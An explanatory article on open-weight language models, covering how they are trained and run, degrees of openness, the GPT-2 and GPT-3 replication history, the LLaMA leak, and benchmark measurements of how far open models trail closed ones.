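# Open and domain-specific language models: how capable text generators spread beyond the leading labs

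## What an open language model is and how one is built

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as do many tools that write software or summarise documents. The few companies that build the most capable models mostly keep them on their own machines and sell access. Other developers publish theirs for anyone to download. These open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

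The developers publish a very large file of numbers. Knowing how they produce it helps explain why it matters so much.

### Training

A model works on tokens, which are common words and pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The model computes these probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which engineers also call parameters, mostly when counting them.

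The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer gathers an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and computer code, and a training program runs the model over it. At each position, the program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −ln *p*. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.01 it is 4.6. The program then works backwards through the calculation to find whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the next token. Grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning help predict text, so the weights come to reflect them over trillions of tokens.

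The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as in an exam paper. To turn it into an assistant, the developer fine-tunes it by continuing the same procedure on a much smaller set of example conversations, in which the assistant gives helpful replies and declines dangerous requests. Most developers then add reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a task, and a person or an automatic check scores them. For code, the check can be whether the program passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This last stage has become more important. The Chinese company Moonshot AI built its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by giving its earlier Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning for coding, 3D design, financial research and long tasks,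 as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes.

A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic in pretraining. For each token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Working backwards to find the adjustments costs about twice as much, another 4. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

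OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.2 × 10^23, FLOP.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out fine-tuning and the work of comparing the tokens in a passage with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the weights. For these models, the rule should count only the active parameters, which are the ones each token uses. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model of the same name in July. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, some 35 times the figure for GPT-3. Using all 975 billion parameters would overstate the result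 nearly 24-fold.

Arithmetic on that scale needs a data centre. The US startup Reflection AI spent two months training its first model, Beam, on several thousand high-end graphics chips, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). Long training runs can also go wrong. When bad data got into Beam's training, Reflection's software rolled the run back to an earlier point and continued from there instead of starting again.

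### Running the finished model

To generate text, a program feeds the model a prompt, gets back a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The program can always pick the most likely token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common in these random draws. The model's weights do not change during generation.

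Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. A model of GPT-3's size therefore needs about 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP to generate a thousand tokens, roughly a billionth of what the training took. This gap is the main reason that publishing weights spreads a capability so effectively. The developer pays for the training once, and everyone who downloads the weights starts with the trained model.

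Memory is the harder constraint because all the weights have to be within quick reach, even if each token uses only some of them. According to TechNode, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. At two bytes each, all the parameters together fill 5.6 terabytes, far more than any home computer can hold in memory. Developers reduce the memory needed through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits with some loss of quality. At half a byte each, the same weights would take 1.4 terabytes. Reflection published several quantized versions of Beam. It also released ready-made settings for the software that serves a model to users, and a small "drafter" model that saves computing power by proposing text for Beam to check.

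Anyone can download the largest open models, but not everyone can run them at home. Sizes vary widely, though. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that among the ten open-weight text generators with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, some were about 400 times larger than others. A small company can rent enough hardware to run a large model, or pay a hosting firm that has already set it up.

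### Degrees of openness

Models called "open" differ in what their developers have released. In a 2023 paper, Irene Solaiman proposed treating release as a gradient. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, still recommends that paper to newcomers and adds that licences, running costs and access to data all affect where a model sits on the gradient. Four positions cover most current releases.

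| Release | What the developer shares | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers, through a chat page or a programming interface | Use the model on the developer's terms, for as long as the developer offers it |
| Open weights | Weights, tokenizer, design of the model, code to run it | Run it privately, keep a fixed version, examine its insides, fine-tune it |
| Open weights with recipes | The same, plus fine-tuning code and testing tools | The same, with less work and a way to check what the changes did |
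| Open source | Weights, full training code, and the data or a detailed account of it, under free terms | All of the above, and build a substantially equivalent model from scratch |

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model is harder to study through a closed service than with open weights. A closed service combines the model with filters, web search, sometimes other models, and hidden instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text. An outsider who sees an odd answer cannot tell which part produced it. The service also changes without warning. OpenAI updated both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and on one test that asked whether numbers were prime, the scores of the old and new versions differed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions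 of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

With open weights, users can run a known version of the model that does not change. They can also see the full set of probabilities the model computes, while a closed service may return only text. These probabilities matter in uses such as medical diagnosis, where a doctor wants to know how confident the model is. A user can ask the model to state its confidence, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the stated figure matches the internal probability. But they judge open weights only sometimes sufficient for working out a model's internal mechanisms, since that can require the training data or the training code.

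Reflection's release of Beam goes a step further. It includes code templates for fine-tuning, called recipes, and testing tools that measure how a customer's changes affect the model's abilities and safeguards.

Open source is a stricter standard, and people disagree about how strict it should be. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has long maintained the definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data ("data information") for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

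The dispute is about that last item. Some critics want developers to release all their training data, arguing that nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model without it. The Open Source Initiative replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Laws that permit training on a text often forbid passing it on, and a hospital cannot publish its patients' records. The definition therefore bases its disclosure requirements on what the law allows. Developers must share data that they may freely redistribute. For data that others can view or buy, they must say where to get it. They must describe data that nobody may share, such as personal records, in enough detail that, for example, another hospital could assemble an equivalent set from its own patients. This seems a reasonable compromise for medicine, but it means that an "open-source"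 model can be trained partly on data that no outsider will ever see.

Few prominent developers meet even the compromise definition. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026, September edition), by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases against it and found that none came with the data recipe. The models that do better are mostly research projects. The report also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. The Open Source Initiative reports that when volunteers tried out the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing parts, restrictive terms or both.

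Half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report carried a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. The initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that this does not make them open-source AI, since the licence covers only what the developer chose to release. Restrictive licences can be hard to enforce, because the developer cannot recall copies once they are circulating and may find it hard to notice a breach of the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

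The weights are enough for someone to use or modify an existing model, whether for good or harmful purposes. The training data and code matter far more to a group that wants to build the next model itself. Most of the policy debate about "open-source AI" is about weights.

### Who publishes open-weight models

People choose open weights because they often cost less to use and let an organisation keep private data on its own machines. They also want control over the system and the freedom to adapt it to their own work, as Amazon (2026) reports hearing from its customers.

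Chinese developers supply most of the heavily used open models. Mozilla found that eight of the top ten models by volume of text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. The ranking leaves out people who go directly to a company such as OpenAI, so it is better evidence of which open models people choose than of the whole market. DeepSeek's models received the most requests on OpenRouter that month. Alibaba's Qwen family passed Meta's Llama in February as the most downloaded on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads against 476 million, according to Mozilla figures reported by UC Today. Other Chinese developers include Z.ai, which publishes the GLM series, and Moonshot, which released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026 after first offering the model through its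 own apps.

American companies have been catching up in the number of open models they release, but not yet in how much those models are used. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July. In early October, several Western firms published models within about a week (Capelouto, 2026, *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*), and Reflection put Beam's weights online on 16 October. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, a model for software engineering and office tasks, under its own licence. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that these companies train on, goes further than the others with its Nemotron models. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, Marcus counts Nemotron as truly open source because Nvidia releases training data and recipes along with the weights. Press coverage seldom makes that distinction. Headlines on both the Beam release and the October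 wave use the term "open source", though Reflection put online weights, fine-tuning recipes and tools for running the model.

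## The argument that others will build comparable models, from GPT-2 to LLaMA

People who favour publishing weights often point to what others will do anyway. Their argument has three steps:

1. Someone outside the leading developer already has a comparable model, or soon will.
2. The people whose misuse one fears could get that model.
3. Withholding the leading model therefore prevents little.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that can be tested against the record from 2019 to 2023. Step 3 may not follow even if both are true, since a short delay may still be worth having.

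### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for a page or more, but only about half its attempts were reasonable, even on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit. It sometimes described physically impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

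OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size, and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. Until then, AI researchers had usually shared their trained models.

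When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. The company expected that withholding the model would reduce the number of organisations that might do so at first, and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

In May 2019, OpenAI adopted a "staged release" of GPT-2. It published a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger versions with selected partners for study. OpenAI reasoned in part that many others could already train a model as capable as the 355-million version. It released the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as model sizes increased.

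The partners used the time to study how credible readers found GPT-2's text. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2 on a scale out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited how small that last gain was as a reason to release the full model. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

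In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, 1.5 billion parameters. Hugging Face had decided against releasing one, as had researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who had built a similar model called Grover. The startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, credited OpenAI's example with influencing Hugging Face and the Grover team.

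So for about six months, several groups could have published an equivalent model but chose not to. Such restraint is fragile because any one group can end it by publishing. Anyone applying step 1 should ask how many capable groups are willing to publish, as well as how many exist.

### Two student replications

In late August 2019 Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than two months before OpenAI released its version. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students with no previous experience in language modelling. They rebuilt GPT-2's dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removing near-duplicates and very short documents. For training they adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. The code saved them much of the work, even though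 the Grover team had held back its large model.

The pair who set out to reproduce GPT-2 put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, though they measured these themselves after trying without success to get details of the evaluation from OpenAI. Still, this is fair evidence that two capable newcomers could reproduce most of the result within six months. They said they published because many others could do the same, and because large models were the best available tool for detecting text that such models had written.

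An earlier attempt went less well. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described how he trained a model of the same size that spring. A Google programme for researchers lent him a cluster of its chips more powerful than the one OpenAI had used, and he ran it for about a week. He spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. He announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

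With OpenAI's help, Leahy then measured the model properly. The usual score is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model scored 109. The best result before GPT-2 was 99. On two other tests, GPT-2 scored 18.7 and 36.5, while Leahy's model scored 43.8 and 202. In an *Addendum*, Leahy wrote that his model was probably no more dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had already released.

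Leahy had matched the hardware and followed the published paper as closely as he could. But the paper left out details of the data and training settings, so he had to guess them. He also used a different method for adjusting the weights because the usual one needed too much memory. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them. He decided not to publish, partly because someone could use even a weak model as a shortcut to a better one. A replication with the same number of parameters can be far worse than the original, so counting replications can mislead unless someone has tested them.

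### The dispute over withholding

Many academics thought OpenAI had overreacted. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative response from language researchers, some of whom called the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for publicity.

Hugh Zhang made a more careful case in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He thought society has to restrict destructive technologies, but that withholding the details would not be enough, since others would rediscover them within years or months. Deceptive technologies, he argued, lose most of their power once people know about them, and Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows that pictures can be faked.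 He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

Eric Zelikman replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main worry was astroturfing, the creation of fake public support. Earlier campaigns either gave themselves away by repeating the same wording or had to pay people to write varied posts. A model like GPT-2 could produce endless short, varied comments for almost nothing, and readers who know such comments exist still can't tell which ones are real. Zelikman expected a copy to appear online within a few months, and he conceded that governments and large corporations, which stood to gain most from such a tool, could build their own. He still defended withholding the model because it gave lawmakers some time and made researchers confront the question while the stakes were low.

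Both writers therefore expected replication, and disagreed about what a delay of months was worth.

Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. OpenAI's own findings give this some support. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use on its own, and it found that detectors improved when they trained on the output of larger models. But OpenAI had published large samples from all four sizes in May, so outside researchers had text to work with, though they could not fine-tune the large model or change how it picked its words. Both techniques make detection harder, and a real adversary would try both.

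Others interviewed for the article were less sure either way. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended it on similar grounds, arguing that the field would need past examples when it had to handle more dangerous systems. Clark returned to the subject in an essay five years later. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his observation that a person can be right about what is coming and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

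### GPT-3 took much longer

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. It then sold access through an API but did not release the weights. The first open model to come close to GPT-3 appeared in May 2022, more than a year after the early 2021 date suggested by how quickly others had matched GPT-2.

Volunteers were the first to try to build a public replica of GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe how software engineers and hobbyists founded the group of that name for this purpose in July 2020 and worked on a chat server that anyone could join. They wanted outsiders to be able to study such a model, including its dangers. One of them was Leahy, who had held back his GPT-2 replica the year before.

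The group assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and published a series of models with 1.3, 2.7, 6 and 20 billion parameters. At its release, each was the largest usable English model of its type that anyone could download. The last, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in early 2022. The group trained it on 96 of Nvidia's A100 chips, in 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each (Black, Biderman and colleagues, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022). That makes roughly 470 billion tokens, so the rule for training compute gives 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (4.7 × 10^11), or 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took more than five times as much. The volunteers never had enough chips to reach their original goal.

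Meta researchers set out to match GPT-3 in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), training a model with the same 175 billion parameters on 992 A100s. They copied most of GPT-3's published settings, drew part of their training text from the Pile, and published a logbook of what went wrong. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The team took more than 100 machines out of service for checks. The loss also shot up several times, and the engineers had to return to an earlier copy of the weights and continue with smaller adjustments. At the peak speed they report, training on 300 billion tokens would have taken about 25 days without interruptions.

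On standard tests without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks, fell behind on three and gave erratic results on the remaining few. It was somewhat weaker than GPT-3 when the prompt included examples. It also produced toxic text more often, repeated itself and handled direct instructions badly. When given a command, it tended to write a dialogue that began with the command. By the time Meta had roughly matched the 2020 GPT-3, OpenAI had published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions.

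OPT-175B was not fully open either. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but gave the largest only to approved researchers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. BLOOM, released in July 2022, was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, to work in many languages.

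| | GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2020 | Early 2022 | May 2022 | July 2022 |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 20 billion | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Electricity for training | 1,287 MWh | not compared | 324 MWh | 433 MWh |
| Who could get the weights | Not released | Anyone | Approved researchers | Anyone |

The later developers matched GPT-3's size with a quarter to a third of the electricity. *BLOOM* (2022), which reports these figures, attributes much of the saving to better hardware.

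### What held the replicators back

Ben Cottier examined this episode for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its weights for every token and had taken at least 10^23 FLOP to train. He counted a replication as successful if the new model had the same design and scored within 2% of the original. EleutherAI's project did not qualify, and OPT-175B only just did, since it was about 2% less accurate on average over 14 tests.

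Cottier's dates show how much the answer to step 1 depends on what one counts. The AI company DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months, but announced it only a year later and kept the weights private. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT-175B, and none had widely available weights. Approved researchers waited 23 months for an equivalent. As late as November 2022, he was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately. The closest, GLM-130B from Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu (now Z.ai), was probably better than GPT-3 but required approval.

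Most of those nine developers matched or surpassed GPT-3 through what Cottier calls incremental research, making their own improvements to known methods rather than copying the model.

Cottier identified computing power as the main obstacle, followed by expertise. His cost estimates cover only computing and have 90% confidence ranges.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
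| Total, with experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run, the figure people usually quote, was only about a quarter of the total in each case. Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that with about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3, while a group with $10 million could afford mistakes and would need only about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large models. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model up to then had come from a well-funded AI company or a partnership with one. That counts against Zelikman's expectation that governments could easily build their own, at least at this scale, though a secret project would not have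 shown up in the study.

DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers, but according to Cottier they did not know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. Once OpenAI showed them, they built their own. He estimated that if OpenAI had not published its findings, nobody else would have made the discovery for about another six months, with a range of one to 18. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the replications more than anything else he looked at. Withholding weights does not slow competitors that can train their own models.

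Donated computing power came second and free software for large-scale training third. Google lent chips to Leahy and the Brown students, the cloud company CoreWeave supported EleutherAI, and the French state provided the machine for BLOOM. None of the recipients paid the full price of their work, so price alone would have been a poor guide to who could replicate a model.

Published details helped too. EleutherAI saved about a month by copying GPT-3's settings, but lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code. Cottier calls this pattern a diffusion cascade, in which datasets, tools and smaller models spread first and make the large model easier to build. The Brown students' use of Grover's code fits this description well.

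These estimates are rough. Many of the ranges span a factor of ten, and Cottier warns that he is generalising from a few similar cases. The order of the obstacles seems more reliable than their estimated sizes. EleutherAI had the published settings, its own dataset and a skilled team, but still fell short because it lacked chips.

Step 2 is different once somebody publishes a model, because others can then run it without training their own. Cottier estimated that by late 2022 hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and money to run a GPT-3-like model themselves. Generating 150 million English words with BLOOM would take a day and cost about $240 in rented computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's service. One strong computer science graduate could set it up in about three months. Producing as much text as 1% of all Twitter posts for a year would cost some $160,000 in computing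 and $250,000 in wages. A well-funded propaganda operation could afford that, but could not have afforded to train the model.

### LLaMA and the leak

In both cases so far, outsiders got a comparable model because someone trained a new one and chose to publish it. They could also get a model through a leak or theft, without anyone doing either. Cottier's introduction to the study mentions these as possible routes, but he left them out of the analysis because they did not seem to have mattered yet for language models. A leak had already mattered for image models. Irene Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

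Language models followed within months. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights for non-commercial use to researchers who applied, much as it had with OPT-175B. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

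LLaMA was stronger than any of the GPT-3 replicas. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many parameters. It was small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. Within weeks, hobbyists had quantized the smallest version and were running it on laptops.

The three routes have different bottlenecks. Independent replication requires each new developer to find the chips and the expertise, which took years for GPT-3. Open publication requires one developer to pay for the training and then choose to share the result, which the restraint of 2019 shows is not guaranteed. A leak depends on how many people hold the weights and how well they guard them. After LLaMA leaked, anyone with the link and enough disk space could download the model Meta had paid to train.

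## How far open models trail the best closed ones

Step 1 of the argument for publishing weights now depends mostly on timing, because outsiders get comparable models after a delay.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by counting the days between its release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open model had done better in the 29 days since Kimi's release.

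Anthropic's lead at that level of ability lasted 64 days. Someone limited to open models on 3 December was working with what closed models could do three months earlier. The lag drops whenever a strong open model comes out, then grows by one day each day until the next one, so the average lag over all days is usually longer than the lag on release days.

Raschka's figures for how far other open models trailed the best closed ones at release range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon's Ergo, with Kimi K3 at 95 and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. Ergo was the best American open model in early December, so an organisation that avoided Chinese models was about six months behind the frontier, compared with about three for everyone else.

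All these figures describe the past. Ihle (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, contrasts them with the question of when open models will match today's best closed one. That is usually what people want to know, but nobody can measure it yet. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's scale, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Epoch's index

A single benchmark, or standard set of test problems, is seldom useful for comparing models for more than a year or two, because weak models fail nearly every problem and later ones solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from school testing for comparing pupils who took different exams.

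*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty. It uses the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores, assuming that a model's score on a benchmark rises roughly in a straight line with capability until the model gets everything right. Because different benchmarks tested some of the same models, the capability numbers also allow comparisons between models that never took the same test.

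In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023. The four-month figure from May 2026 covers 1 January to 28 May 2026, when the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it redrew its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treated it as level, which is a generous rule. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months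 to six.

According to Epoch AI, the best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gap is roughly seven months of progress, which is similar to the previous estimate. "Four months" is probably the lower end of what Epoch's data support.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind, or eight

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with closed models that were about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found almost the same lag using another Artificial Analysis index, which combines about ten benchmarks.

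Two government bodies found longer lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only the ability to hack computer systems, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives different results for short and long tasks. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro in five fields and put it about eight months behind.

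| Tests | Closed model that V4 Pro matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's long simulated attack | None tested; it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

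Much of the spread comes from whether the tests are public. A developer can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, or let the questions themselves slip into the training data. Neither is easy with a test that outsiders have not seen. CAISI used two tests of this kind. PortBench, which it built itself, asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 measures abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a set of its puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. V4 Pro did badly on both, as CAISI's scores show:

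| Field | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
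| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

Ihle's analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, is the broadest comparison of public and private benchmarks. It covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For most of the 17, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points, finds the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one, and records the time between them. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each counted as a lag of 4.3 months. By this method, open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones.

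Some of that difference may be an artefact of the testing. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. The organisers of ARC-AGI-2 have to send its puzzles to the companies' own services to test closed models. Either could raise closed models' scores. Testers also tend to run open models through outside hosting firms to keep their questions private, and a faulty setup can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. These problems don't explain the PortBench result well, since CAISI kept the test to itself and ran V4 Pro on machines it had set up. Ihle suspects, without much data, that the gap on real work is larger still, because closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

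CAISI saw the same pattern in a second open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly weaker there than even the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

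The gap also depends on the length of the task. AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. In its long test, The Last Ones, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks, but on the network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. AISI also treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

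### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI reached its eight months with a statistical model much like Epoch's, but applied to individual tasks. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescales ability so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

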